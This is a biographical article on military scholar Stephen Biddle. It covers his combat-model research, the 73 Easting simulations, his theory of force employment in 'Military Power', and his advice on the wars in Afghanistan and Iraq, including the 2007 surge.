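# Stephen Biddle: Military Analyst, Columbia Professor and Adviser to US Commanders

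## Harvard and the Institute for Defense Analyses, 1981–2001

Stephen Biddle (born 1959) is an American scholar of war and, since 2018, a professor at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs. He argues that force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons, explains victory and defeat better than the number or quality of the weapons. Scholars read his work because it offers a testable theory. According to Columbia University, he also served on General David Petraeus's strategic assessment team in Baghdad in 2007 and on General Stanley McChrystal's in Kabul in 2009. These temporary teams reviewed each war for the general in charge.

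Biddle received an AB in fine arts, mostly art history, from Harvard College in 1981. He worked as a defense analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research corporation in Alexandria, Virginia, that does studies for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and other parts of the Pentagon. He later returned to Harvard for a master's (1985) and a PhD (1992) in public policy, with a dissertation on what makes land forces better suited to attack or to defense. According to the curriculum vitae on file at Columbia University, he was a research assistant at IDA from 1980 to 1983, a consultant from 1983 to 1987 and a member of the research staff from 1987 to 1997.

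### Combat models and early reports

From 1981 to 1983 Biddle ran computer models of a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, written in 400,000 lines of the programming language Fortran. A combat model is a set of equations or a computer program that predicts losses and ground gained when two forces fight. Typically the analyst enters each side's weapons and positions, and the program then steps through the war in short intervals. In each interval it works out what each side's fire destroys, subtracts the losses, moves the front line and starts again. The simplest textbook version has only two equations. If *B* blue weapons face *R* red ones, then

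$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -rR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bB$$

where *r* is the number of blue weapons that one red weapon destroys per unit of time, and *b* is the reverse. Everything about the red crew (whether it can shoot, whether its target has dug in) has to fit inside *r*. An analyst who takes *r* from the technical performance of the gun has assumed that the crew doesn't matter much.

Biddle came to doubt that the models were accurate, and in a 2006 interview at Berkeley he traced his book *Military Power* (2004) to those doubts. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he argued that most such methods count weapons and their technical features and so misjudge real military power. The RAND analysts Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal also criticized the Pentagon's models, naming their weakness "the base of sand problem", according to the Dupuy Institute, which studies combat models.

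The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, his research institute at Columbia, lists his reports from these years, beginning with *Analysis of U.S. Antitank Trends* (April 1981) and followed by studies of chemical weapons and NATO's nuclear forces. He and the political scientist Peter Feaver edited *Battlefield Nuclear Weapons* (1989). In his chapter, he examined whether conventional forces could replace those weapons, a question he had already addressed in a two-volume IDA study in 1986.

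By 1991 he was directing projects. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (August 1991) dealt with force-to-space ratios, roughly the number of troops per kilometer of front. The Cold War was ending, both sides in Europe were cutting their armies, and nobody was sure how thin a line could get and still hold. Two projects on landmines and arms control followed, in June 1994 and May 1996. *Revolutionary Change in Warfare* (September 1995) dealt with the subject that would soon dominate his work, the supposed revolution in military affairs. This is the claim that new technology is changing war so abruptly that updating forces gradually is not enough.

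### The Gulf War puzzle

Much of the evidence for that revolution came from the Gulf War of 1991. *Victory Misunderstood*, published in *International Security* in the fall of 1996, disputes the usual reading of that war. Biddle began with the coalition's low losses. In less than six weeks, 795,000 US-led coalition troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 dead, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, a very lopsided victory, was more than ten times as high. The best published forecast of coalition casualties in the Gulf was too high by a factor of three, most by a factor of more than ten, and some official projections reportedly by a factor of more than 200.

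The standard explanation for the coalition's low losses was technology, and Biddle tested each part of it. Bombing alone could not account for them, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armored vehicles survived the air campaign. The elite Republican Guard lost less than 24 percent of its tanks to it. Most of the conscripts at the border gave up, but the Guard fought. American crews heard small-arms fire hitting their hulls, and one Guard division counterattacked after dark. Biddle estimated that at least 600 Iraqi tanks and 600 other armored vehicles actively resisted. They destroyed about 40 coalition armored vehicles, 15 of them tanks. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks had destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks.

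The US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though they fought mainly in M60A1s, a 1960s design without thermal sights (which detect heat through darkness and dust). If better tanks explained the coalition's success, the Marines should have lost more. At the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest M1A1 tanks almost always lost their mock battles against a practiced opponent equipped to simulate Soviet T-72s.

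Other writers attributed the result to Iraqi weakness. John Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy* (1995), complained that well-known commentators had explained the victory with scarcely any attention to Iraqi morale. Biddle agreed that the Iraqis fought badly but thought this couldn't fully explain the result. The Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Argentine conscripts in the Falklands in 1982 were also badly outclassed, yet their attackers suffered loss rates at least ten times the coalition's. This is probably the weakest step in the argument. Biddle conceded that gaps in skill are hard to measure, so he could say only that nobody had shown the gap of 1991 to be unusually large.

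His own explanation was that skill and technology multiply each other's effects. The Guard, for example, piled loose sand around its tanks rather than digging them into the ground as Western crews do. A sand berm barely slows a modern tank round, and on a flat desert it gives away the tank's location from thousands of meters away. This mistake would do limited harm against infantry with light machine guns, but it can lead to the loss of a whole brigade against enemy tanks with thermal sights and 120 mm guns that can kill with their first shot at 3,000 meters.

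Air power worked partly in the same way. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles. When their outposts failed to report the ground attack, many crews took the first explosions for another air raid and stayed under cover while American tanks hit their empty vehicles. Only a skilled attacker can exploit such openings, and a defender who digs in properly and posts working lookouts removes most of them.

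### Re-fighting 73 Easting

To test this, Biddle used a battle that analysts had recorded in unusual detail. On February 26, 1991, in a sandstorm, three troops (company-sized units) of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. The lead troop, under Captain H.R. McMaster, destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles in the battle. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

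After the war, IDA, the Army and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle from documents, surveys of the ground and interviews with participants. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle 1992) describes a version that runs on Janus, an Army simulation that tracks each weapon separately and leaves part of the outcome to chance. Biddle took the historical battle as his base case and varied two Iraqi errors (berms and lack of warning), two coalition advantages (thermal sights and control of the air) and the tightness of the American formation. Losses are given out of 68 American vehicles.

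| Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | Coalition side | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berms | None | As in the real battle | 2 |
| Dug in | Yes | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Dug in | None | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Berms | Yes | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| Berms | Yes | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Berms | None | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Berms | None | No thermal sights, no control of the air | 40 |
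| Berms | None | Full technology, formation strung out | More than 25 |

Iraqi losses also fell, from 86 vehicles to about 30, when both errors were corrected. Correcting just one hardly helped the Iraqis. The table also shows why Biddle rejected explanations that simply add up causes. Removing thermal sights raises American losses by 14 vehicles when the Iraqis make both mistakes, and by about 37 when the Iraqis have warning but still sit behind berms. If the effects of skill and technology simply added together, the increase would be about the same in both cases.

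Biddle distrusted combat models, but he based a test on one. The test required less of the model than had been required of the Fortran programs, because he started with a known battle and changed only a few things at a time. The base case came close to the real result, with two vehicles lost in the model and one in the battle.

But two details in his footnotes affect how far to trust the numbers. Janus gives every crew American-quality skill by default, so the run with almost 50 losses simulated something close to American soldiers in Iraqi tanks, rather than Iraqis who had learned two lessons. That figure, his most striking, also depends heavily on how the tanks were dug in. Biddle assumed sloped pits that hide a tank completely until its commander sees a target. When Army analysts ran Janus with tanks dug in only up to the turret, they got results much closer to his runs with one error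 left uncorrected. Biddle took this as more evidence that partial improvement doesn't help a defender.

Biddle concluded that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between armies of equal skill, and he did not consider this a revolution. He therefore thought the Pentagon would be making a mistake if it cut training to pay for faster modernization.

### The 1997 exchange

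A year later *International Security* published three critical articles together with Biddle's reply, "The Gulf Debate Redux". In 1997 IDA published his longer, point-by-point version, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, which is blunt in tone.

Daryl Press, as Biddle reports the argument, held that either skill or technology would have been enough alone. His evidence for skill was Burqan, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. For technology, he cited Wadi Al Batin, where the Iraqis fought at close range and still could not stop the M1A1. Biddle answered that Press had changed the question. Press was explaining a one-sided victory, but the 1967 victory had also been one-sided, and Biddle wanted to explain why the loss rate was ten times lower than it had been then. He added that Burqan was mainly a defensive fight, which is easier than assaulting prepared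 positions. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored only four to 11 hits, which suggested that the Iraqis lacked skill. They still knocked out four M1A1s, so the tanks were not invulnerable.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle had built a theory almost entirely on a simulation of one short engagement and had neglected air power. They preferred to explain the result by "situation awareness", meaning how well each side knew what was happening around it. Biddle replied that the simulation filled about eight of the article's 40 pages, and that his theory included air power among the technologies it required. He acknowledged a missing footnote. He rejected the suggestion that bombing had made the Iraqis inept, because they had fought about as badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious air threat.

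Thomas Keaney also credited air power and called 73 Easting unrepresentative. Biddle pointed out that the battle involved about 100 of at least 1,200 armored vehicles Iraq had placed in the coalition's path, and that fights against the rest went much the same way.

Biddle seems to have the better of this exchange on the question he had set himself. But he could not cite a real battle from 1991 in which skilled Iraqis met the coalition's full technology, because there wasn't one. Press himself agreed that the Iraqis were far less skilled in every engagement. So the claim that a good defense would have blunted American weapons rests on Janus, the mock battles in the Mojave and deduction. In 2018, The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* still used Biddle's article to argue that Chinese military writers had drawn the wrong lesson from the war by overlooking skill and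 training.

### University posts and prizes

Biddle began his academic career while working at IDA. From 1985 to 1987 he was a predoctoral fellow at Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, now the Belfer Center. After leaving IDA he became an assistant professor of political science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. His Columbia University curriculum vitae lists that post from 1998 to 2002, which overlaps with his first year at the Army War College.

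The Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for analysts who apply mathematics to military problems, gave him three prizes in this period. *Victory Misunderstood* won the Barchi Prize for the best paper at the society's 1996 annual meeting (his curriculum vitae dates the award to both 1996 and 1997). He won the Impact Prize in 1999, with no paper named, and the Rist Prize in 2000 for "The Interaction of Skill and Technology in Combat", written with Michael Fischerkeller and Wade Hinkle and published in 2002. The three also wrote *Beyond Firepower*, an IDA report on how to include skill in combat models.

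## The Army War College and the book Military Power, 2001–2005

In June 2001 Biddle joined the Strategic Studies Institute, the US Army War College's research arm, in Carlisle, Pennsylvania. The college is a school for senior officers. He started as an associate professor and later held the Elihu Root chair in military studies. The United States went to war in Afghanistan four months after he arrived.

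The sources differ slightly on when he left. The Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank that hired him next, announced the move on February 2, 2006, in *Defense Expert Stephen Biddle Joins the Council to Study U.S. National Security* (2006). Five weeks later, *Council Senior Fellow Stephen Biddle’s Military Power Awarded Prize for Best Book* (2006) gave January as his starting date, which is probably right. His curriculum vitae at Columbia University lists the Root chair under 2006 only, so either he held it for a few weeks or that year is approximate.

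### Testing the Afghan model

In the fall of 2001, small teams of US special forces joined Afghan militias, identified Taliban positions and called in precision air strikes. The Taliban lost the country in two months. Many commentators and some Pentagon officials saw this combination, known as the Afghan model, as a new way of war. They believed that American air power did the killing, while the local allies only had to keep stray enemies away from the Americans, mop up survivors and occupy the empty ground. Since almost any militia could do that, they reasoned, the United States could topple other governments the same way, with Iraq's the obvious candidate, and make deep cuts in its own ground forces. Skeptics answered that Afghanistan was a fluke. General Wesley Clark, a former NATO commander, called the Taliban "the least competent adversary we've faced since the Barbary Pirates."

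In *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, Biddle (2002) rejected both views. He drew on 46 interviews with American participants, from special forces sergeants to a major general, and inspected one of the battlefields in April 2002.

Biddle told skeptics that the Taliban's army was really several armies. The Afghan Taliban often ran, but the foreigners, above all al Qaeda, mostly did not. The foreigners made up less than a quarter of the force but did much of the fighting in the important battles. Skeptics also stressed the Afghan custom of changing sides in mid-war. Biddle argued that Afghans defected because the Taliban were losing, rather than the other way around. The decisive battle in the north, at the hamlet of Bai Beche, took place on November 5, before the mass surrenders at Mazar-e-Sharif on November 10 and Konduz on November 26.

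Against the enthusiasts, Biddle argued that the model could work almost anywhere only if spotters and sensors found the targets, bombs killed them, and the ally's job was easy. In October 2001 all three conditions often held. At Bishqab, American spotters could see Taliban positions from 8 to 10 kilometers away. But within weeks the enemy learned to smear vehicles with mud, dig in and hide. For Operation Anaconda in March 2002, US forces turned every available sensor on a 10-by-10-kilometer battlefield and still found fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions before ground troops ran into them. Even when US forces found a position, bombing did not always kill its defenders. On one hill, five craters from satellite-guided bombs surrounded a command post whose garrison kept fighting until American infantry overran it.

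That left the allies with hard fighting. At Bai Beche, al Qaeda defenders withstood more than two days of bombing and then repelled a cavalry charge by the warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum's forces. A second charge began when the horsemen mistook a warning order for an order to attack. American bombs already in the air landed seconds before the cavalry arrived, closer timing than anyone would have dared to plan. The riders galloped through the dust and came out behind the defenders, who fled.

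The most useful comparison is between two attacks on a dug-in al Qaeda position at the Arghestan Bridge, near Kandahar. On December 5 a militia that the attached American commander described as "an armed mob" attacked it. The militia's men bunched up in the open, and the defenders drove them back repeatedly despite American air support. The next day a better-trained Afghan faction, which used the terrain and coordinated its moves with the bombing, took the position.

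Biddle concluded from such cases that American air power decides a fight between ground forces of roughly equal skill but cannot rescue an ally that is far less skilled than its enemy. He saw this as ordinary 20th-century warfare with unusually heavy fire support. Armies had been combining fire with movement since 1918.

The evidence supports Biddle's main point, though it is thinner than the number of interviews suggests. All 46 interviews were with Americans, so his account of the enemy's plans and state of mind is mostly inference. At the bridge, the second attackers faced men who had already fought for a day. The Army, his employer, also had an obvious interest in hearing that ground forces still mattered. But Biddle advised using the Afghan model wherever good allies were available, and warned against automatically sending American ground troops into every conflict.

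Richard Andres, Craig Wills and Thomas Griffith gave the enthusiasts' fullest answer to Biddle in "Winning with Allies" (*International Security*, winter 2005/06). They argued that air power makes the ally's job easier than Biddle allowed. They reasoned that an enemy that masses to stop a ground attack becomes a target for aircraft, but if it scatters and hides, it can't hold its ground even against modest infantry. They cited northern Iraq in 2003, where Kurdish fighters and American special forces pushed back regular Iraqi divisions.

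Biddle replied in the same issue with "Allies, Air Power, and Modern Warfare". He maintained his 2002 position that the model sometimes works but needs allies whose skill and motivation roughly match the enemy's. Northern Iraq is a poor test of the disagreement because many of the Iraqi regulars there had little intention of fighting. The retired general Robert Scales told Congress in 2003 that some of these units had lost nobody and were still useless. A better test would pit a weak ally against a determined enemy, as the fighting at the Arghestan Bridge did, and that case supports Biddle.

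### The invasion of Iraq

Biddle also directed the War College's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he published as *Toppling Saddam* (2004) and as the article "Speed Kills" (2007). The study draws on 176 interviews with participants from both sides, many of them recorded in Kuwait and Iraq within weeks of the fall of Baghdad. He tested a view close to the official one, that speed, precision and superior information had beaten the Iraqis before they could burn their oil fields or force a siege of Baghdad.

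He gave Congress his preliminary findings on October 21, 2003, at a hearing that the House Armed Services Committee published as *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The coalition had overthrown Saddam Hussein in 21 days, with fewer than one in 2,300 of its troops killed in action.

Biddle found that the speed of the invasion had made little difference to the survival of the oil fields. Of 250 wells in the key parts of the Rumailah field in the south, the Iraqis had wired only 22 for demolition. They set off nine, which caused seven fires. They had more than 48 hours after the war began to wire others, but there was no sign that they had tried. The Kirkuk field in the north stayed in Iraqi hands for about three weeks, and nobody destroyed a single well. Somebody had even piled dirt around some of them as protection. Whether Saddam never gave the order or his men ignored it, the wells would probably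 have survived a slower invasion too.

Speed also did not break the Iraqi army's will to fight, because much of the regular army had already lost it. In one battalion of 520 men, 90 deserted before the bombing started, and only 150 were left when their commander surrendered. Biddle thought the pace might even have backfired on March 23, when an American maintenance company took a wrong turn into Nasiriyah and drove into an ambush. The rapid advance may have contributed to the error, and the apparent Iraqi victory may have encouraged soldiers who had planned to desert to stay and fight.

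Biddle argued, as he had about 1991, that Iraqi mistakes multiplied the effect of the coalition's weapons. This time the mistakes were poor marksmanship and badly chosen positions. He thought that almost any one of the coalition's major technical advantages would have been enough given the gap in skill, but that all of them together might not have been enough without it. He again warned against cutting training to pay for modernization, and now warned against cutting troop numbers as well.

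The two other witnesses gave more credit to new methods. Scales praised how American air and ground forces had worked together. Andrew Krepinevich, who ran a defense think tank, said precision warfare had matured and suggested that the Army might not need five or six heavy divisions. But both described the Iraqis as inept, and Krepinevich thought the German army of 1940 would have beaten them easily. They disagreed with Biddle more about what the United States could safely cut than about what had happened in Iraq.

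As in the Gulf War study, Biddle had no skilled Iraqi army to use for comparison. This time, though, he could point to a real enemy, al Qaeda in Afghanistan, that had used cover well enough to survive modern bombs and force a fight at close range, although it was small and was defeated.

### The theory of *Military Power*

Biddle's 2004 book, *Military Power*, combines these studies into a general theory. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted existing explanations of victory into three families, based on numbers, technology and force employment. In the first, the side with more troops, money or industry wins. In the second, the side with better weapons wins, or, in a variant popular among political scientists, the weapons of each era favor either attackers or defenders in general. Biddle thought most scholars and officials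 relied on the first two and neglected the third.

Biddle's argument starts from the fact that by 1914, machine guns and artillery could destroy any mass of men moving in the open. Armies on the Western Front spent the next four years learning how to move under such fire, and Biddle calls the methods they had worked out by 1918 the "modern system."

At the tactical level, meaning within a single fight, attackers spread out into small groups that move separately and use the terrain for cover. While one group moves, others fire at the defenders to keep their heads down. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together because each can deal with threats that would stop another. For instance, infantry can clear anti-tank teams from a wood, and tanks can destroy machine guns that pin infantry down. Defenders also hide, disperse and combine their weapons.

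At the operational level, where commanders arrange whole divisions and corps, the attacker chooses the place. An attacker can thin out most of the front and mass troops at one point, so a defender who spreads everyone evenly along the line will be outnumbered there. Modern defenders respond with depth and reserves. They hold the front lightly and prepare more positions for kilometers behind it. The attacker has to fight through each in turn, losing men, time and contact with the supporting artillery, while the defender's reserves travel to the threatened sector and counterattack. The attacker must either break through quickly and send troops into the enemy's rear or settle for a limited gain.

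The theory changes what one should expect from better weapons. A rough way to put Biddle's point (his own formal model is more elaborate) is to take *r*, the rate at which one red weapon destroys blue ones in the textbook equations, and split it in two:

$$r = k \times e$$

Here *k* is how many fully exposed targets the weapon would destroy, and *e* is the share of blue's force that is actually exposed. Suppose new technology raises *k* from 1 to 10. Losses to each enemy weapon then rise from 1 to 10 for an army that moves in the open, with *e* = 1, but only from 0.05 to 0.5 for an army that exposes 5 percent of its force. The second army loses less after the tenfold improvement in weapons than the first lost before it.

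Biddle argued in *Military Power* that the same technology has opposite effects depending on how armies use their forces. When only the attacker has mastered the modern system, the theory predicts a breakthrough with few losses, and better weapons for the attacker make the result more lopsided. When only the defender has mastered it, even a much larger attacker should fail with heavy losses. When both have, attackers can still take ground, but slowly and with losses. Numerical superiority then matters more, and a technological edge matters less than most people expect.

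Biddle argues that some armies don't use these methods, even though they work well, because they are difficult and create political problems. Scattered groups need sergeants and lieutenants who can make decisions alone, which takes long training and a willingness to trust them. A dictator who fears a coup may not want capable, independent officers. Defense in depth means letting the enemy overrun some of the country at first, which is hard to justify to the people who live there.

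### The tests, with Goodwood worked through

Biddle tested the theory on three operations, then with statistics, and then by simulation. He chose the two older operations because the usual explanations get them wrong. One was Operation Michael, which the Germans launched on March 21, 1918. German infantry moved in dispersed groups behind suppressive fire, broke through a British defense that had only partly adopted depth and kept too many men near the front, and advanced up to about 65 kilometers. By the usual explanations, the attack should have failed like its predecessors, because the two sides were close to equal in numbers and the weapons of the day supposedly favored defenders.

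Operation Goodwood, in Normandy from July 18 to 20, 1944, is the reverse case. The British had superior numbers, command of the air and a mass of tanks. Biddle's Afghanistan monograph describes an opening bombardment in which more than 4,500 aircraft, the artillery of three corps and the guns of three warships delivered over 8,700 tons of explosives onto seven kilometers of German front in less than three hours, or about 1,240 tons per kilometer. By his estimate, the whole two-day German barrage at Verdun in 1916 came to about 1,200 tons.

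Three British armored divisions then drove into the gap. The Germans stopped them and destroyed more than a third of all the British armor on the continent. The British should have broken through if firepower and numbers decided battles.

Force employment explains the result better. The German defenses were deep, so the bombardment wrecked the forward positions but left many guns behind them in action. Woods and buildings cover only 26 percent of the battlefield on a modern map, but more than 80 percent of its one-kilometer squares contain some, so the defenders had plenty of places to hide. The British tanks outran their infantry and artillery and crossed open fields in large groups, in view of hidden anti-tank guns. German reserves had time to arrive.

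Operation Goodwood is strong evidence that massive bombardment does not guarantee a breakthrough. It is weaker evidence about why attacks fail, because historians still disagree about whether the British commander, Bernard Montgomery, wanted a breakthrough or mainly meant to tie down German tanks while the Americans prepared to attack farther west. The more limited aim would explain the lack of a breakthrough more easily than it would explain the British tank losses.

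Technology looks most decisive in the third case, the 1991 Gulf War, where Biddle built on his earlier articles. In the statistical chapter, he could test force employment only indirectly, because large datasets of wars and battles record troops and weapons but not whether soldiers used cover or generals kept reserves. If his theory was right, troop numbers and weapon quality alone should predict results poorly, and the gap between the best and worst performances should widen as weapons improve. He reported that the data fit these predictions, but other theories could explain the same patterns, so this evidence is weaker than the case studies. For the experimental test, he returned to the simulations of 73 Easting.

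### Objections from the 2005 exchange

The *Journal of Strategic Studies* gave the book a roundtable in June 2005. Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen, in *Evolution or Revolution?*, called it "a major contribution to the analysis of military power". Their title refers to the point Biddle had most to prove, that the modern system would outlast the new technology. By his own account, armies had to remake themselves between 1914 and 1918, and a theory built on the years since then cannot rule out another such change. Biddle could show that none had happened by 2003, even in the wars that people most often cited as proof.

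Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, asked in his essay whether Biddle had a theory of war or only a theory of battle. An army can take ground and lose few men yet achieve nothing its government wanted, as was happening to the United States in Iraq when the roundtable appeared.

Biddle answered his critics in the same issue, in "Military Power: A Reply". He had already conceded a good deal of Freedman's objection in the book by confining his theory to conventional land warfare, leaving out guerrilla and nuclear war, and measuring success by ground, casualties and time. The objection doesn't show that he was wrong within those limits, but it does mean that the book isn't a guide to winning wars. The title, *Military Power*, is perhaps broader than the theory.

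In its post, the Dupuy Institute also questions whether Biddle's three families of explanation (numbers, technology and methods) are the only ones. Morale, leadership and surprise, for example, do not fit easily into any of them.

### Prizes and medals

*Military Power* won four prizes. The Council on Foreign Relations gave it the silver medal of the Arthur Ross Book Award for 2005, before Biddle worked there. The Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences gave it the 2005 Koopman Prize for the best publication in military operations research, and the Army War College Foundation gave it the 2005 Madigan Award for the best book by a member of the college's faculty. It also won Harvard's Huntington Prize for the best book on national security, worth $10,000. The publisher dates the Huntington Prize to 2004 and Biddle's curriculum vitae dates it to 2005, but according to the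 Council on Foreign Relations he received it on March 9, 2006, at the Army and Navy Club in Washington.

The Army gave Biddle its Superior Civilian Service Medal in 2003 and 2006, according to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies.

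## Advice on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2006–2021

In early 2006 Biddle moved to Washington as senior fellow for defense policy at the Council on Foreign Relations. The American occupation of Iraq was going badly. Insurgents, mostly Sunni Arabs, were fighting US troops and a new government dominated by the Shiite majority and the Kurds. Over the next 15 years Biddle testified to Congress about Iraq and Afghanistan at least ten times and joined several of the reviews that commanders ordered when the wars went wrong.

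### Iraq as a civil war

In "Seeing Baghdad, Thinking Saigon" (*Foreign Affairs*, March/April 2006), Biddle argued that the Bush administration and most of its critics wrongly treated the Iraq war as another Vietnam. As the Wilson Quarterly's *It's Not Vietnam!* summarizes his reasoning, guerrillas and the government in a Maoist people's war compete for people who could support either, so better services and a stronger national army can win them over. He called Iraq a communal civil war, in which people mostly had a side already, by sect or ethnicity, and were fighting for their group's survival. Better services, such as trash collection, would not change anyone's side, and building up the national army could make the war worse because Sunnis saw the army as a Shiite and Kurdish militia.

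Biddle wanted a power-sharing deal first and a bigger Iraqi army afterward. To get the deal, Washington would threaten the Sunnis with a US-backed Shiite-Kurdish force, and threaten the Shiites and Kurds with an early withdrawal or even American support for the Sunnis. It would be hard to convince one group that the United States would stay and fight while convincing the others that it might leave or change sides. Biddle conceded that the Iraqis might be unable to settle and that the American public would dislike a plan with no early withdrawals.

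One reply in *What to Do in Iraq*, a *Foreign Affairs* roundtable that summer, agreed with much of Biddle's diagnosis. Hoffman and Crowther, in *Strategic Assessment and Adaptation*, say that al Qaeda's bombing of a Shiite shrine in Samarra on February 22, 2006, triggered Iraq's civil war. Biddle thought the war had begun well before then, by the scholarly standard of 1,000 battle deaths with at least 100 on each side.

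### The White House meeting of December 2006

On December 11, 2006, Biddle and four other experts met President Bush in the Oval Office. A bipartisan commission under James Baker and Lee Hamilton had just recommended a gradual withdrawal. The main alternative, which became the surge, was to send five more Army brigades and change methods so that American troops would live among Iraqis and protect them.

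The Washington Examiner's *How Bush Decided on the Surge* describes the advice given to Bush. Jack Keane, a retired general, argued for more troops and made the strongest impression. Two other retired generals, Wayne Downing and Barry McCaffrey, opposed this. McCaffrey said he had called it a "fool's errand", according to HeraldNet's *Bush holds to Iraq plan* (2007). He wanted to keep American troop numbers steady and give the Iraqi army far more armored vehicles and helicopters, the Sun Journal reported. The scholar Eliot Cohen told Bush to listen to younger officers as well as generals. Biddle, a Democrat, criticized the commission's gradual retreat.

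It is less clear whether Biddle also urged Bush to send more troops. The Washington Times (2011) counted him among advisers who had "banded together" to devise the surge and persuade the White House to adopt it. That probably overstates his enthusiasm. Three days before the meeting he had published "There Is No Middle Ground" in the *Guardian*, and two days after Bush announced the surge he published "A Gamble at Long Odds" in *The National Interest*. Both titles fit the position he took before Congress the following July, when he defended the surge as a reasonable choice that would probably fail.

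The meeting seems to have changed little. According to the Washington Examiner, Bush already favored a surge when the formal review began in October. Keane's briefing strengthened that preference, and Keane then briefed Vice President Cheney the same afternoon.

### Petraeus's team in Baghdad

Petraeus took command in Iraq in February 2007. Knowlton (2010) writes in *The Surge* that his Joint Strategic Assessment Team analyzed the war, tested his ideas and drafted recommendations for his campaign plan. H.R. McMaster, by then a colonel, led the team. His troop had led the fight at 73 Easting, the battle Biddle simulated on a computer. David Kilcullen, an Australian expert on counterinsurgency, also belonged to the team, which finished in late April. Petraeus recalled that he had let the study run long to gain time.

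Biddle co-wrote the report, and the Army gave him its Commander's Award for Public Service in Baghdad that year. Petraeus and the US ambassador, Ryan Crocker, used the team's work in their new plan, according to News On 6's *U.S. Tactics For Stabilizing Iraq Are Being Refined, But Basic Strategy Remains* (2007). The plan put more emphasis on negotiating with insurgents who might reconcile and on removing hardened sectarians from the government and security forces. According to The New York Sun's *War Plans Set 2008 as Goal for Stability*, the goal was local security by summer 2008, with Iraqi forces able to maintain it after about another year.

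All this was close to Biddle's view of the war in 2006, but by 2007 many people in Baghdad saw the war as sectarian, so it is hard to say how much of the plan came from him. He publicly doubted one idea the planners were considering, a large, rapid expansion of the Iraqi army. He told the Associated Press in May that this would be difficult because it was hard to build a nonsectarian army at all. He stressed that he was giving his personal view and had no authority to discuss his work for the team.

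### Surge or withdrawal

In the summer of 2007, Congress was looking for a compromise that would bring some troops home. Biddle opposed such a compromise in "Go Deep or Get Out" (*Washington Post*, July 11, 2007). Two weeks later, he gave a House subcommittee the full argument in *Evaluating Options for Partial Withdrawals of US Forces from Iraq* (Biddle 2007).

He called the surge a "long shot gamble" that was much more likely to fail than to succeed. Only about a quarter of 54 civil wars since 1945 had ended in a negotiated settlement, and he put the odds in Iraq well below that. But failure could lead to mass killing and possibly a regional war among oil producers. He thought complete withdrawal was also defensible, because if the United States was going to fail anyway, leaving sooner would save American lives and let the Army start rebuilding.

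His testimony has no equations, but a simple one shows why he rejected the middle. Let *p* be the chance that staying stabilizes Iraq, *L* the loss this would avert and *C* the cost of staying. Staying is worthwhile if

$$pL > C$$

Because *p* was small and *L* was huge and uncertain, reasonable people could disagree about whether the inequality held. If a partial withdrawal shrinks the chance of success, *p*, proportionally more than the cost, *C*, it is worse than the surge when the inequality holds and worse than leaving when it doesn't. The case against partial withdrawal therefore depends on whether the chance of success really would fall faster than the cost.

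Biddle tried to show the problems with each proposal for giving US troops in Iraq a narrower role. Troops who only trained Iraqis would have to live with Iraqi units while violence rose around them and split those units along sectarian lines. Troops on the borders could seal the western desert but not the long frontier with Iran, so weapons would keep reaching the Shiites, and Sunnis would see the Americans as their enemies. Troops hunting al Qaeda from desert bases would lose their main source of information, civilians who talked because Americans were there to protect them. Without help from Turkey, which had reasons to refuse, a garrison in Kurdistan would depend on supply lines of more than 400 miles through a civil war.

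The border and Kurdistan arguments are the most concrete. The case against training is weaker, since Biddle treats American combat troops as almost the only thing restraining the violence. He also urged Congress to make the Pentagon plan for withdrawal, because the administration feared a leaked plan would look like an admission of failure.

The surge went much better than Biddle expected. Monthly American deaths fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December, and Iraqi civilian deaths also fell steeply. One success doesn't prove that the odds were good beforehand. In his testimony, Biddle had already pointed to an unexpected revolt by Sunni tribes against al Qaeda in Anbar Province, west of Baghdad, and to signs that it was spreading. If it did spread, he said, ceasefires with one faction after another might eventually bring something like stability.

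### "Testing the Surge"

Five years later Biddle and the political scientists Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro tried to establish why the violence had fallen. "Testing the Surge" appeared in *International Security* in 2012. They compared four explanations:

- The surge did it, through more troops and better methods.
- The Sunni Awakening did it. This was the tribal revolt, in which former insurgents stopped fighting the Americans and turned on al Qaeda.
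- Sectarian cleansing had run its course. Once militias had driven their enemies out of mixed neighborhoods, they had few people left to kill.
- The surge and the Awakening each needed the other.

Biddle and his co-authors relied mainly on a newly declassified military database of almost 200,000 violent incidents, with dates and places, and on 70 structured interviews with coalition officers about the areas where they had served. The officers could say what American units had been doing in an area and when local Sunnis had joined the Sons of Iraq, the armed neighborhood groups that the Americans paid. The authors matched those dates to the incidents and compared the trend in violence before and after the groups formed.

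If the surge alone had been enough, violence should have fallen quickly even before local Sunnis changed sides, but it usually didn't. In about two-thirds of the areas where this could be tested, violence fell faster after the Sons of Iraq formed than before.

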